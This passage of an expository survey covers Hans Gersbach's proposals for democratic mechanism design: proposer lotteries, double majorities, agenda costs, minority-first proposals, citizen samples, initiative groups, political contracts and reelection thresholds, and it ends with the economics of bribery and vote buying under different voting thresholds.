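| Delay | The proposer can keep an issue off the agenda and gains from a deadline | Little reason to wait, as the next proposer is unknown | People due to propose soon have a reason to vote no |

The lottery has the smallest premium, but only if approval is final. Tasos Kalandrakis found in 2004 that each new proposer can take everything when every approved division becomes the next status quo. If Cleo has all 60 francs and Ann becomes the proposer, Ann needs to offer Ben only 1 franc to take the other 59. Next time, Ben or Cleo can do the same to her. The shares might average out over many years, but each year's division would be extremely unequal, which is bad for people who dislike risk.

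Rotation guarantees everyone a turn, which a lottery does not. In three independent lotteries among three people, each person has a 30% chance of never winning. In 101 lotteries among 101 people, the chance is 37%. The guarantee is worth less if the decisions differ in importance, because somebody's turn may come in a year with little to divide. A group could draw a new random order for each cycle, but near the end of a cycle everyone would know who had yet to propose, and the proposers' premium would rise again.

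Rotation can also cause delay. In the three-person example, Ben has reason to vote no because he proposes next, but Ann and Cleo agree at once because Ann can buy Cleo's cheaper vote. If the rules required unanimity, Ann would also have to satisfy Ben, who could expect more from waiting. When later proposals can replace earlier ones, the last position is the valuable one, and members will argue over when the session ends and who may speak before it does.

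Whoever controls the agenda is also an attractive target for outside interests. Ali and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Alexander Fouirnaies, which found that interest groups contribute more to the campaigns of legislators with procedural authority. A permanent chair can build a lasting relationship with such donors. Rotation breaks up these relationships, but outsiders know in advance whom to approach and when. A lottery held just before the proposal gives outsiders the least time to act, though it also gives the winner little time to write a good proposal. Rotating the order of speakers is different when the rule also guarantees the minority the first proposal, because the minority then goes first regardless of whose turn it is.

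## Rules that bind the proposer

Lotteries and rotation change who writes the proposal, but whoever gets the turn can still use it for private gain. Gersbach and his co-authors have also designed rules that limit what an agenda setter can gain by restricting what a proposal may contain, making its author pay when it fails, or putting it up against a rival proposal.

### Double majorities, agenda costs and a ban on subsidies

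Everyone can see who gains from a new road, but nobody can see who would feel safer with more police on the streets. An agenda setter who wants more police therefore cannot tax only the people who benefit. Gersbach dealt with this case in a working paper of 2002, reissued in 2005, by adding three rules to a flexible threshold:

- **A ban on subsidies.** Taxes may pay only for the project.
- **A double majority rule.** The proposal needs the required share of votes among the people it would tax and, separately, among everyone else.
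- **Agenda costs.** The agenda setter pays a fine if the proposal fails in certain ways.

The required share is (T − Vl) / (t − Vl), where T is the tax per head, Vl is the project's value to a loser, and t is the lowest tax that any taxpayer would pay. This is the earlier formula for taxed projects, with t replacing the winners' benefit. If the share of citizens who pay tax is larger than this threshold, the proposal needs everyone's consent.

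The earlier project costs 4 per head in taxes and is worth 10 to winners and −2 to losers. Suppose only the winners know that they value it at 10. The agenda setter proposes to tax 40% of the citizens 10 each, so the threshold is 50%. The setter cannot tell winners from losers, so the taxed and untaxed groups contain the same mix. If 55% of citizens are winners, 55% of each group votes yes and the project passes. It is worth 4.6 per head, more than its cost. If only 45% are winners, it is worth 3.4 per head, less than its cost, and it fails in both groups.

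With a single count of all the votes, the setter could cheat by charging 20% of the citizens 20 each. The threshold would fall to 6/22, or 27%, the same as if winners gained 20. With 45% winners, the winners who pay nothing make up 36% of all voters, so the bad project would pass. The double majority rule prevents this because no taxpayer would vote to pay 20 for a benefit of 10, so support among taxpayers would be zero. No proposal can pass if every taxpayer would pay more than a winner gains.

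The double majority, which Gersbach describes in his 2022 survey as a protection for minorities, protects them only in part. When the project passes with 55% support, the other 45% of taxpayers each pay 10 for something that also does them 2 of harm. Taxing everybody equally would spread the burden, but every proposal would then charge 4 each, and the threshold could no longer vary. Gersbach proves that no constitution with equal taxes for all reaches the optimum when both the winners' share and their benefit are uncertain. Requiring equal taxes only among those who pay does not cause this problem.

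Agenda costs are meant to deter opponents of a good project from applying to write the proposal in order to block it. Suppose everyone knows that winners make up between 30% and 60% of the citizens. Even at 60%, the project is worth doing only if each winner gains at least (4 + 0.4 × 2)/0.6 = 8. The constitution then sets two separate fines for the agenda setter, one if the project fails and the lowest proposed tax was below 8, and another if fewer than 30% of all voters vote yes.

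A winner who gains 10 never has to pay a fine. Proposing a tax of 10 avoids the first fine, and support cannot fall below 30% because every winner votes yes. A winner who gains only 6 knows that the project cannot be worth doing and does not apply. Opponents do not know whether winners gain 10 or 6, so any proposal they make might lead to a fine, and they do not apply if the fines are high enough.

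It therefore helps that opponents don't know the winners' benefit. If everyone knew it and only the winners' share were uncertain, winners and opponents would gain equally from being the agenda setter, because both would escape a tax that averages 4. No fine could then deter opponents alone. Gersbach's solution is to let everyone apply and to set the fine so that even an opponent prefers a serious proposal to one that is sure to fail. In the example, the fine must be at least 2, and it can't exceed 4 times the odds that the project is worth doing, so the solution works only if those odds are at least one to two.

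The fines may also have to be very high. Gersbach's proof assumes that nobody would support a tax above the winners' benefit, but winners who are exempt from the tax would. An opponent could propose to tax 10% of the citizens 40 each. Those citizens would reject the proposal and stop the project, while the other 90% of winners would still vote yes. Support would fall below 30% only if winners made up less than a third of the citizens. If the share of winners is equally likely to be anywhere between 30% and 60%, the chance of this is one in nine. Stopping the project can save an opponent 6 on average, so the fine may have to be as high as 54. A fine that high might also deter real supporters from applying, since they could not be sure that others gain as much as they do.

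Gersbach shows that a suitable threshold would be enough on its own if a benevolent official wrote every proposal and only the share of winners were uncertain. The fines are needed because anyone can make a proposal.

### The minority proposes first

A rival proposal can do the work of the fines. Gersbach, Imhof and Tejada (2019), in *Channeling the final say in politics*, study a large legislature whose members know who gains from a project, who loses, and whether it is worth doing. They do not know exactly how much each member cares. When the project's supporters are in the minority, the procedure is as follows:

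1. A supporter proposes whether to build the project and which members pay or receive money.
2. An opponent sees this proposal and makes a second one.
3. The members choose between the two by simple majority. A tie goes to the second proposal.

Payments must add up to zero, and both proposers must pay at least as much as anybody else. The status quo is an option only if one of them proposes it.

Suppose there are seven members and the project costs nothing. Three members gain 3 each and four lose 1 each, so the project is worth 5 in total, but an ordinary vote would reject it by four to three. The first proposer offers to build it, charges both proposers 6, and pays 4 to each of the other three opponents. The second proposer has two replies worth considering:

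| Member | First proposal | Reply A: project, no payments | Reply B: no project, payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| First proposer (supporter) | −3 | 3 | −1.2 |
| Two other supporters | 3 each | 3 each | 3 each |
| Second proposer (opponent) | −7 | −1 | −1.2 |
| Three other opponents | 3 each | −1 each | −1.2 each |

Both replies beat the first proposal by four votes to three, with the votes of the two proposers and the two other supporters, who are indifferent and vote for the second proposal. Stopping the project costs 1.2, because the first proposal promises 3 to everyone except the proposers and the second proposer has to match that for two members. Accepting the project costs only 1, so the second proposer chooses Reply A. The project goes ahead and nobody pays anything.

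Suppose instead that each supporter gains only 1, so the group would lose 1 in total from the project. A similar first proposal would promise the others only 1 each, and the second proposer could stop the project at a cost of 0.4. The first proposer would have to pay 0.4 too. The first proposer foresees this and so proposes keeping the status quo. The second proposer does not change that proposal, because a proposer can never receive money.

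The procedure is too strict in a small group. The seven members should build the project if each supporter gains more than 1.33, but under the procedure they build it only if each supporter gains at least 2.5. The gap shrinks quickly as the group grows. With 50 supporters and 51 opponents, the two thresholds are 1.02 and 1.06.

When stakes vary within each camp, the choice of the second proposer matters. An opponent who loses far more than the others would pay to stop even a good project, and one who loses very little would let a bad one through. Suppose supporters in a large legislature gain 3 on average and opponents lose 1, with individual stakes up to 0.2 higher or lower. The project is worth doing if at least 25% of the members support it. Any opponent can serve as second proposer if support is below 20% or above about 27%. In between, Gersbach and colleagues can guarantee the best result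 only if the second proposer's loss is the right size. At 25% support, that loss must be no more than about 1.07, while just below 25% it must be almost 1.2.

The scheme adds a selection stage to find suitable proposers. Members bid for the right to go first, and a lottery picks one of the highest bidders. The highest bidders get their money back, and everyone else pays what they bid. The members then elect the second proposer from those who apply. If a project with minority support is worth doing, its keenest supporter has more at stake than any opponent and makes the highest bid. If it is not worth doing, the strongest opponent applies to be the second proposer, and the majority elects that person.

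Gersbach and colleagues conclude that this always leads to the best outcome. But they do not explain what would stop opponents of a barely worthwhile project from electing someone who loses too much from it to accept it.

The cost of taxation weakens the result further. If λ is 0.2 and everyone within a camp has the same stake, the guarantee no longer covers cases where support is between about 21% and 38%. The threat is also risky for the first proposer, who would lose 3 if the second proposer made a mistake and the first proposal won. Gersbach and colleagues compare this threat with the Catalan parliament's 2005 draft of a new regional constitution, which deliberately went too far to gain leverage over the Spanish parliament.

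### A sample of citizens reports first

The two-proposal procedure requires members to know who gains and who loses. *Information sharing in democratic mechanisms* (Britz and Gersbach, 2020) studies the case where people know only their own preferences. In its procedure, a random sample of citizens answers a yes-or-no question, and an agenda setter makes a proposal after seeing the result. The aim is to reach the Condorcet winner, which here is the amount the middle voter wants.

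As an invented example, a town can build a park of up to five whole hectares. A park of q hectares costs each resident q²/2, so someone who values a hectare at 2 wants two hectares. The residents do not know which of two situations they are in:

| Value of a hectare to a resident | Share of residents if demand is low | Share of residents if demand is high |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35% | 15% |
| 2 | 35% | 20% |
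| 5 | 30% | 65% |
| **Condorcet winner** | **2 hectares** | **5 hectares** |

Officials ask the sample whether the park should be larger than three hectares. If everyone answers honestly, 30% say yes when demand is low and 65% when it is high.

In the simplest version of the procedure, the whole town then votes once, between the proposal and no park. This can go wrong in two ways. Britz and Gersbach call the first "exploitation". If demand is low, an agenda setter who wants a large park can propose three hectares. It passes because 65% prefer it to no park, although 70% would rather have two hectares.

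They call the second problem manipulation. Suppose the agenda setter proposes whatever the answers indicate. Residents who value a hectare at 0.5 would rather have no park than pay 2 for two hectares that are worth 1 to them. If they all answer yes, the share of yes answers rises from 30% to 65%, the setter proposes five hectares, and 70% of the town votes against the proposal. If demand is high, their false answers make no difference, because the setter would have proposed five hectares anyway. Britz and Gersbach prove that no procedure with one round of answers and one vote avoids these problems in every case.

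Their solution adds a vote and a conditional reward:

1. The sample answers the question, and the agenda setter makes a proposal.
2. Everyone votes between the proposal and the next lower amount.
3. Everyone votes between the winner and the status quo.
4. If the original proposal wins both votes, the agenda setter and the members of the sample pay no tax for it and receive a payment.

People who pay no tax want the largest park that can win both votes. If demand is low, that is a park of two hectares, because one of three hectares would lose to it. Residents who value a hectare at 0.5 gain 1 from a free park of two hectares, so they no longer want the proposal to fail. Sample members get their reward only if the agenda setter proposes the right amount, which the setter can do reliably only if the members answer honestly.

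The payment is necessary because the tax exemption may not be enough. An agenda setter who values each hectare at 5 gains 10 from two free hectares. If the setter proposes four hectares instead, the proposal loses the first vote to three hectares, and the setter pays 4.5 for a park worth 15, a gain of 10.5. A payment of more than 0.5 removes this incentive. If the town could build only two or five hectares, the tax exemption and a single vote would be enough, because an oversized proposal would fail.

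Everyone else has to cover the exempt people's share of the cost. Exempting 1% of the town raises the others' taxes by about 1%, plus the cost of the payments. This burden almost disappears if the sample is small enough. But the model has infinitely many citizens, so even a tiny fraction of them gives an exact picture. In a real town, a sample of 100 could easily tell 30% from 65% but not 48% from 52%. Voters may also object that the person who proposes a tax does not have to pay it.

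### Initiative groups that pay more

Initiative-group constitutions do the opposite and charge the people who ask for a project more than everybody else. Gersbach analyses them in a chapter of *Redesigning Democracy*. They resemble the Initiative Group Scheme that he suggests as a remedy for Minority Voting. There are two stages:

1. Citizens decide whether to join a group in favour of a project. If the group does not reach a minimum size, the status quo stays.
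2. A lottery picks a member of the group, who proposes how to pay for the project. Everyone then votes, and the proposal needs a set number of votes.

All members of the group must pay the same tax, and all non-members must pay a single tax no higher than the members' tax. Proposers therefore cannot tax the rest of society for their own benefit or gain from pure redistribution.

Suppose a project costs ten citizens 2.5 in total, ignoring the cost of taxation, as Gersbach does here. Four citizens gain 1 each and the rest are indifferent. Three of the four can form a group and pay 0.83 each. Nobody else pays anything, so the plan passes even under unanimity. If only two citizens gained, each would have to pay 1.25, and they would not propose the project. With unanimity and no minimum group size, the project goes ahead only when it is worth its cost, whatever the cost is. A fixed threshold cannot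 achieve this, because three yes votes would be the right requirement at a cost of 2.5 but too few at a cost of 5.

This changes if the project harms somebody. Suppose the project costs 2.5, five citizens gain 1 each, one loses 1, and four are indifferent, for a net gain of 1.5. The rules require equal treatment, so to compensate the loser, the group of five who gain must pay 1 to each of the five non-members. The group would pay 7.5 in total for a benefit of 5, so unanimity blocks the project. Gersbach proposes requiring fewer votes but a larger group.

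He tests this with ten citizens and a project that costs 2 in total. Each citizen has a 30% chance of gaining 1, a 20% chance of losing 1 and a 50% chance of being indifferent.

| Rule | Average total gain | How often the project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect decisions | 0.458 | 25% |
| Group of at least 4, then 8 votes | 0.430 | 29% |
| No group, equal taxes, 4 votes | 0.370 | 35% |
| Group of any size, then all 10 votes | 0.220 | 9% |
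| No group, equal taxes, 6 votes | 0.151 | 5% |

The best initiative-group rule closes about two thirds of the gap between the best fixed threshold and perfect decisions. The group of four shows that enough people gain from the project, and the eight-vote requirement usually stops it when it would harm three or more people.

These results assume that everyone knows everyone else's benefits and that supporters can agree on who joins. In the example with four supporters, the three who form the group gain 0.17 each while the one who stays out gains 1, so each would rather be the one who stays out, as with the yes votes under Minority Voting. Opponents might also join the group, hoping to win the lottery and then propose nothing. Gersbach replies that if the group chose its proposal by majority vote, a few opponents could not block the project and would expose themselves to the higher tax. He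 leaves open what happens when people know only their own benefits.

### What people must know and what a court can check

Taxes, payments and vote counts are on record, but benefits and losses are not. A constitutional rule is therefore easier to enforce if it depends only on what a court can check in the records.

| Rule | What people must know | What a court must check |
|---|---|---|
| Double majority, agenda costs and subsidy ban | Their own benefit, and roughly how large the winners' share and benefit can be | Taxes, votes in both groups, the losers' loss, and the limits used to set the fines |
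| Minority proposes first | Who gains, who loses, and whether the project is worth doing | The order of the proposals and the payments to proposers |
| Random sample | Their own preferences and the possible mixes of preferences in the population | The draw, the votes, and the exemptions and payments |
| Initiative group | In the model, everyone's benefits | The size of the group, its tax rate and everyone else's, and the votes |

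The 2002 package is the hardest to enforce because, like the earlier flexible thresholds for taxed projects, it depends on how much the losers lose. Gersbach suggested that a constitutional court might have to estimate this loss. He also thought that flexible and double majorities need open ballots, which would limit them to smaller communities. But two kinds of ballot paper would probably be enough for the double majority, since officials need only a total for each group.

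For the two-proposal procedure, the court would need to know which side is the minority. This is easy if a policy benefits only families with two or more children, but otherwise the procedure has to rely on the selection stage. The limit on payments to proposers is easier to check. Gersbach and colleagues suggest that the US Congress could forbid the sponsors of a bill from adding earmarks, which are spending for their own districts. A court could enforce this by reading the bill. Two sponsors could still get around it by each adding the other's earmarks to their own bill.

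## Contracts and reelection thresholds for politicians

The rules discussed so far concern what people vote on and how, but office-holders also make many decisions without a vote. A mayor can work little, favour friends, or repaint the town hall instead of replacing the sewers. Voters can respond only at the next election, when they each cast a single vote on everything the mayor did in four years.

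That ballot is a weak check because incumbents have an advantage. VoxEU (2012) puts the reelection rate of members of the US Congress at about 90%. Part of the advantage is deserved, since people who have won an election tend to be better candidates. But Gersbach points out in *Redesigning Democracy* that voters may also keep an incumbent because the name is familiar, because the economy happened to do well, or because they expect no better from the challenger. An incumbent who can count on 55% of the vote for such reasons can lose 5 points through idleness or self-interest and still win.

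### Political contracts

Gersbach has worked since the late 1990s on a remedy he calls a political contract, a candidate's written promise to achieve something specific, with a reward for success or a penalty for failure. Unlike an ordinary contract, it has no second party. An independent authority certifies the promise before the election and rules at the end of the term on whether the office-holder kept it. The contract binds only the candidate who wins. Contracts are voluntary, but Gersbach expects competing candidates to offer them because a promise backed by a penalty is more credible.

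Ancient Athens held its officials personally liable for their conduct. They answered for it with their own money, and the citizens' assembly had some of them executed. VoxEU's *Vote-Share Contracts and Democracy*, published in 2007, reports that some Canadian provinces have used political contracts. It also says a German party leader suggested in 2005 that ministers in the state of Baden-Württemberg should lose 10 to 30% of their salary if the government missed its aims. Nobody had acted on the suggestion when the article was published.

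A promise can go into a contract only if an outsider can check it. It can be a number, such as an unemployment rate or a level of debt, or an event, such as the opening of a bridge or the repeal of a law. "More social justice" is too vague. Gersbach hopes that contracts will make voters trust vague promises less. An office-holder who breaks the contract can lose part of their salary or pension, or the right to stand again.

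Incentive contracts can give politicians a reason to pursue long-term projects. Suppose a mayor can either repaint the town hall, which earns the mayor credit this term, or replace the sewers, which benefits the town only next term. A mayor who cares little enough about the next term will repaint the town hall, even if voters promise reelection in return for the sewers. Gersbach therefore lets candidates offer a contract that pays them later if the long-term project succeeds. In one version, it pays even if they are no longer in office.

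A candidate who values money next term at half its present worth needs a payment of 4 to choose the sewers, while one who values it at 80% needs only 2.5. In the model both ask for 4, because the less patient candidate could not credibly promise the sewers for less, so the more patient one does not need to ask for less. Gersbach assumes that the more patient candidate wins ties, so this candidate is elected and keeps the extra 1.5. The town still gains if the sewers are worth enough to cover the payment.

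The weakness of such contracts is that politicians can meet a target without achieving its purpose. A minister who has promised lower unemployment can hire people the state does not need, and a government can change how it counts the unemployed. Gersbach would fix the definition in advance and use contracts only for what can be measured, leaving voters to judge the rest. An office-holder who met the target by neglecting everything else would then lose the election if voters could see the neglect. Often they cannot, which is one reason for wanting contracts.

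### A threshold that screens well and one that screens too hard

Vote-share contracts avoid the measurement problem because officials already count votes. The candidate promises not to take office again without winning a stated share of the vote, such as 55%. Voters can base their decision on anything they noticed during the term, including things no contract could define.

Suppose politicians' abilities are spread evenly from −10 to 10, so the average newcomer has an ability of 0. At the next election, an incumbent gets 50% of the vote, plus 5 percentage points for being well known, plus 1 percentage point for each unit of ability. A newcomer replaces any incumbent who falls short of the reelection threshold.

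| Threshold | Lowest ability that wins | Share of incumbents who win | Their average ability | Average ability of the next office-holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −5 | 75% | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 55% | 0 | 50% | 5 | 2.5 |
| 60% | 5 | 25% | 7.5 | 1.9 |
| 63% | 8 | 10% | 9 | 0.9 |

A threshold of 55% screens well because it exactly cancels the advantage of being well known. Every incumbent who is worse than the average newcomer leaves, and every better one stays. A threshold of 60% does no better than 50%, and 63% is too high. At 63%, the few incumbents who stay are excellent, but nine out of ten lose office, including many good ones, and the next office-holder is usually an average newcomer.

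Without the 5 points for being well known, a simple majority would already screen perfectly in this example, and any higher threshold would remove good incumbents. The basic model in *Redesigning Democracy* has no such advantage, yet Gersbach finds that the best threshold is above 50% because of its effect on effort.

In that model nobody, including the politician, knows a politician's ability at first. Voters see only results, which depend on effort plus ability, so they can mistake effort for ability. Extra effort affects reelection only if the incumbent would otherwise fall just short of the threshold. Under simple majority rule, such incumbents have average ability, but under a higher threshold they are abler and would achieve more in a second term. Because politicians also benefit from the projects they carry out, a higher threshold gives them more to lose by falling short, so they work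 harder.

The best threshold balances this gain against the loss of good incumbents. It is

1/2 + γ² / (4c × D),

or 100% if the formula gives more. Here γ is the value of a unit of effort or ability to each citizen, c measures how costly effort is to the politician, and D is the distance between the two candidates' political positions on a scale from 0 to 1. The threshold is lower when effort is costly. It is also lower when the candidates are far apart, because even an able incumbent then wins few votes from the other side.

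If politicians who cannot run again still put in effort worth 4 points of ability, the best threshold by the model's formulas is 54%. It removes incumbents with abilities between 0 and 4, which lowers the average ability of the next office-holder by 0.4 but raises first-term effort by 0.8. A threshold of 58% raises effort and lowers ability by 1.6 each, so it is no better than 50%, and any higher threshold is worse.

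The model assumes that every level of ability is equally common. If most politicians are instead close to average in ability, few incumbents come near a high threshold, so extra effort rarely affects whether they are reelected, and a high threshold could make them work less. The case is therefore stronger for a slightly higher threshold than for a much higher one.

### Why rivals offer the best threshold

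An incumbent has no reason to accept a reelection threshold above 50%, but a candidate who has not yet won office may accept one. In Gersbach's model, all citizens benefit equally from an office-holder's effort and ability, whatever their politics, so they agree on the best threshold, here 54%. The two candidates' political positions are equally far from the median voter's, so that voter chooses between them by their contracts. A candidate who offers 50% or 60% loses to a rival who offers 54%. Both therefore offer 54%, and each wins half the time.

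Competition produces higher thresholds only when candidates are evenly matched. A candidate whom most voters clearly prefer for other reasons could offer a 50% threshold and still win. Competition is therefore least likely to raise the threshold in safe seats, where incumbents have the least to fear. A law could impose a higher threshold there, but lawmakers would need to know how burdensome effort is for politicians and how much ability matters. Competition was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

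### Politicians who know how good they are

In Gersbach's second model, politicians know their own ability but voters do not. Weak office-holders can therefore imitate strong ones by working harder. If all office-holders produce the same results, voters learn nothing about their ability, so every incumbent looks average and wins reelection with exactly 50% of the vote.

Any threshold above 50% ends this, because an incumbent who looks average can no longer reach it. Suppose again that abilities run from −10 to 10, that each point is worth one point of the vote, and that being well known brings no votes. With a threshold of 52%, incumbents who produce the same results must have an average ability of at least 2 to be reelected, which requires everyone below −6, the weakest fifth, to drop out of the group. Imitation then takes more effort than the weakest are willing to make, so they put in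 ordinary effort and lose.

The threshold therefore serves a different purpose in each model. When politicians do not know their own ability, it makes them work harder, but some good incumbents lose office. When they do know it, the threshold mainly stops weak incumbents from passing as strong ones.

The second result is less certain because the model has many equilibria. At 52%, the cutoff could lie anywhere from −6 to 0. Gersbach assumes that all the equilibria are equally likely when he proves that the best threshold exceeds 50%. He accepts that 50% may be best if holding office is very valuable, because weak incumbents then work very hard to imitate strong ones. If a higher threshold makes these incumbents give up, citizens lose the benefit of that work.

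### Experience and polarization

A higher threshold also removes people who have learned the job. *Higher bars for incumbents and experience* (Gersbach and Müller, 2017) adds experience to the model in which politicians discover their ability only in office. Both candidates still offer the same threshold, which is above 50% and is the best one for society. According to Gersbach's 2022 survey, the extra effort and the removal of weak incumbents outweigh the lost experience.

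The best threshold rises with the value of experience. Voters know that experience is useful, so an experienced incumbent of a given ability wins by a larger margin and can meet a higher threshold. Gersbach expects the opposite in the chapter of *Redesigning Democracy* on politicians who know their ability. If office-holders learn on the job, he argues, the threshold should be lower, because even slightly below-average incumbents are then worth keeping. The value of experience alone therefore doesn't determine whether the threshold should be higher or lower.

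Thresholds may also affect which policies incumbents choose. Suppose voters' favourite policies are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the incumbent's policy is 20 and the challenger's is 80. If everyone votes for the candidate with the nearer policy, each gets 50% of the vote. An incumbent who needs 55% has to move to 30, and one who needs 60% has to move to 40. At 70%, the incumbent would have to move to 60, past the centre, and might prefer to pursue their own favourite policy for one term and then leave office.

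In *Using Re-election Thresholds to Curb Political Polarization*, Gersbach, Muller and Tejada study a similar question in a two-period model where changing a policy is costly. According to the survey, one intermediate threshold both minimizes polarization and maximizes utilitarian welfare. A higher threshold still reduces polarization compared with simple majority rule, but incumbents lose too often, and each change of government brings costly policy changes.

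### Matching one's own past result

A reelection threshold can also depend on the incumbent's past vote shares. *History-Bound Reelections* (Gersbach 2020) proposes a score-replication rule, under which incumbents must match the highest vote share they have ever won for the same office. Newcomers need only a simple majority.

Gersbach thinks the strict rule is usually too strong and proposes weaker versions. For example, a candidate might first win with 64% because the opponent is caught up in a scandal, and then get 60% at the next election.

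| Version | Needed at the second election | Result with 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Highest past share | 64% | Loses |
| Average of past shares | 64% | Loses |
| Highest past share minus 5 points | 59% | Wins, and needs 59% next time |
| First election does not count | 50% | Wins, and needs 60% next time |

In a model with three terms, suitable versions of this rule make office-holders pursue their own preferences less while keeping the able ones in office. A practical advantage over a threshold set by law is that nobody has to estimate the best threshold. But the rule treats a lucky landslide as a measure of ability. It also makes a big victory a burden by raising the threshold for reelection, so a candidate expecting 65% of the vote might prefer 55%. As a counterweight, the survey mentions that politicians with large vote shares tend to get seats on more important committees.

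The American Economic Association's summary of the paper also raises the objection that an official who needs a very high vote share may avoid taking a principled stand on a divisive issue. The need to keep voters from both camps discourages extreme policies, but it also discourages necessary ones that a large minority hates.

### Contracts tied to an information market

Vote shares are a poor guide to policies whose effects appear only after the election. Gersbach suggests using an information market for these policies. People trade bets on whether the incumbent will win the election after next, by which time voters will know how the policy turned out, and the price serves as an estimate of the incumbent's chance of winning. Before taking office, the candidate promises not to stand for reelection if the price is below a stated level.

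Suppose a term in office is worth 10 to a politician, and following a personal preference is worth another 2. The right policy is unpopular. There is a 20% chance that voters learn it is right before the next election. Otherwise they reelect the incumbent only for choosing the popular policy. By the election after next, everyone knows which policy was right, and only a politician who chose it can win again.

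| Choice | Politician who wants the right policy | Politician who wants the wrong policy |
|---|---|---|
| Right but unpopular | 16 | 14 |
| Wrong but popular, elections only | 18 | 20 |
| Wrong but popular, with the contract | 10 | 12 |

With elections alone, even the politician who wants the right policy chooses the wrong one, because it brings an 80% chance of a second term. Under the contract, the wrong policy leads to a low price and no second term, so both types choose the right policy.

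In one of Gersbach's calculations, the popular policy is right 60% of the time, and politicians value following their own preference a tenth as much as a term in office. Voters' chance of discovering the truth early is equally likely to be any value from 0% to 50%. Under these assumptions, the contract raises the share of right decisions from 73% to 98%. It has no effect on politicians who care at least as much about their preferred policy as about a term in office.

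If traders are well enough informed, the price is above one half after a right decision and below it after a wrong one, so voters only need to check that candidates promise a price of at least one half. They should not simply choose whoever promises the highest price, because a candidate could then promise an unreachable price, win one term and do as they please.

Incumbents might also push up the price by betting on themselves, directly or through others. Gersbach would forbid this and use the average price over the whole term, so manipulation would have to continue for years. Rich backers might still consider that a reasonable campaign expense. A more basic problem is that the market predicts only who will win the election. If incumbents win 90% of the time because voters know their names, the price will usually be above one half, however they have governed. The model avoids this by assuming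 that voters at the later election judge incumbents only on whether their policy was right.

Voters could also consider the market price themselves when they vote. Gersbach finds that if they based their decision on it alone, the contract would add nothing to the gains from the market.

### When candidates compete on pay

Competition between candidates leads to the best threshold in Gersbach's model, but not to the best salary. In a chapter on the limits of political contracts, he lets two candidates of different ability each name the salary they want for the coming term.

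Suppose there are 101 citizens and λ is 0.2. The better candidate would bring every citizen a benefit of 3 and the other candidate 2.4, but holding office would cost the better candidate 20 and the other 10. If the public sets one salary for the office, about 19.2 is enough to make the better candidate run and win. If the candidates name their own salaries, the better one can ask for 50 more than the rival and still win. Each of the 100 people who pay the extra 50 loses 0.6 in taxes, the same amount they gain from having the better candidate. If neither candidate asks for a negative salary, the winner's salary is between 50 and about 60.

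The extra salary is only a transfer, but funding it through taxes wastes another 6 to 8. With smaller populations, competition can also result in the weaker candidate winning when a fixed salary would have brought in the better one. Gersbach adds that rich candidates could offer to work for nothing, which poorer rivals could not match. He therefore advises against letting candidates set their own pay for each term. His advice does not rule out the sewer contract, which pays only for a result.

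### Losing candidates in office, renegotiation and the independent authority

If an incumbent who needs 55% gets 53%, the challenger can take office with 47%, even though most voters chose the incumbent. The score-replication rule can produce even stranger results, because an incumbent in a safe seat might need 75% and could then lose to a challenger with 26%. A higher threshold also means that opponents need to persuade or bribe fewer people to remove an incumbent whom most voters want to keep.

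In the survey, Gersbach proposes a run-off between the challenger and a new candidate, so that the winner has the support of at least half the voters. In a safe seat, the same party would probably keep the office with a different person, which is roughly the rule's aim. VoxEU's 2007 article also mentions a run-off between two new candidates. Gersbach finds similar results for vote-share contracts if a run-off replaces the challenger's automatic victory. A run-off requires another election, and a majority still loses the person it wanted.

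A vote-share contract makes a difference only when the incumbent has won more than half the votes but less than the promised share. The majority that voted for the incumbent then has good reason to cancel the contract. If a simple majority could do so, the contract would have no effect. Gersbach wants contracts to state in advance how they can be changed, with approval by a supermajority in parliament. Such a clause is sensible for a promise to balance the budget, which a war could make harmful. Vote-share contracts need it less, since voters can take a war into account when they vote. A governing party with enough seats could also use the clause to keep its own leader in office.

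The independent authority is another weak point. A review of *Redesigning Democracy* published by the Cato Institute, an American think tank, calls the proposals creative and worth considering, but notes that the book does not discuss the authority's possible conflicts of interest. Gersbach suggests that an existing institution, such as the German president, could do the job. The authority would have little to decide under a vote-share contract, which only requires comparing two numbers, but it would have more room for favouritism when judging whether a government has completed a stage of a health reform.

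The review also discusses how hard it is to motivate politicians to introduce reforms at all. Gersbach writes that political contracts would require changes to constitutions and laws. Most of the people who would have to approve those changes are incumbents, and a higher threshold would make their reelection harder.

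## Bribery and vote buying under different thresholds

A reelection threshold gives office-holders a reason to please voters, but an outsider can still pay them to do something else. The price of a corrupt decision depends partly on how many votes the decision needs to pass.

Suppose a bill would cost each member of a 100-member assembly 1 unit of money, and a developer who would profit from it pays members to vote yes. A payment slightly above 1 unit makes a yes vote worthwhile however the others vote. Passing the bill therefore costs the developer about 51 units under simple majority rule, 67 under a two-thirds rule and 100 under unanimity.

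The order reverses for a good bill that would give each member 1. To block it, a firm has to buy 50 no votes under simple majority rule, 34 under a two-thirds rule and 1 under unanimity. The price of passing the bad bill and the price of blocking the good one always add up to 101, so raising the threshold lowers the price of blocking by as much as it raises the price of passing.

If a bill would cost each of 100 members 1 and earn a developer 60, then under simple majority rule the developer will pay 51 members 1 each to pass it, although the members lose 100 in total. Only unanimity makes the developer pay for all the harm. But under unanimity, a firm that would gain 2 from stopping a bill worth 1 to each member can do so by paying one member 1, and the members forgo 100.

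### Promises to decisive voters

A vote buyer can pay far less by promising more to voters who turn out to be decisive. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó 2004; journal version 2007) describes three neighbours who jointly own a green space and vote on selling it cheaply to a developer, where two yes votes are enough. Suppose the sale would cost each neighbour 10,000 dollars. The developer promises each of them a cent for voting yes, plus 10,000 dollars if that vote is decisive.

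If the other two neighbours vote the same way, the third neighbour's vote doesn't change the outcome, so voting yes gains a cent. If the other two split, a yes vote passes the sale, but the developer covers the loss and adds a cent. Each neighbour is better off voting yes in either case, so all three do. No single vote is then decisive, so the developer pays only three cents in total. Talking beforehand doesn't help, because anyone who promised to vote no would still gain a cent by breaking the promise.

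The method works in a group of any size and under any threshold short of unanimity. A bill that needs 99 of 100 votes still has one to spare when everyone votes yes. Under unanimity, every yes vote is decisive, so the developer has to compensate everyone in full.

Unanimity does not protect a good bill in this way. The firm can promise each member a cent for voting no, plus full compensation for the loss of the bill if theirs is the only no vote. Everyone then votes no, so the firm defeats the bill by paying each member only a cent. The method would fail only if a single yes vote could pass a bill, because the firm would then need every member to vote no.

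The buyer must be able to see how people voted, and the voters must believe the buyer's promises and care only about the result. If voting yes hurts a member's conscience or career, the developer has to pay for that too. If that takes 0.2 per member, for example, the bad bill in the assembly would cost the developer about 20.

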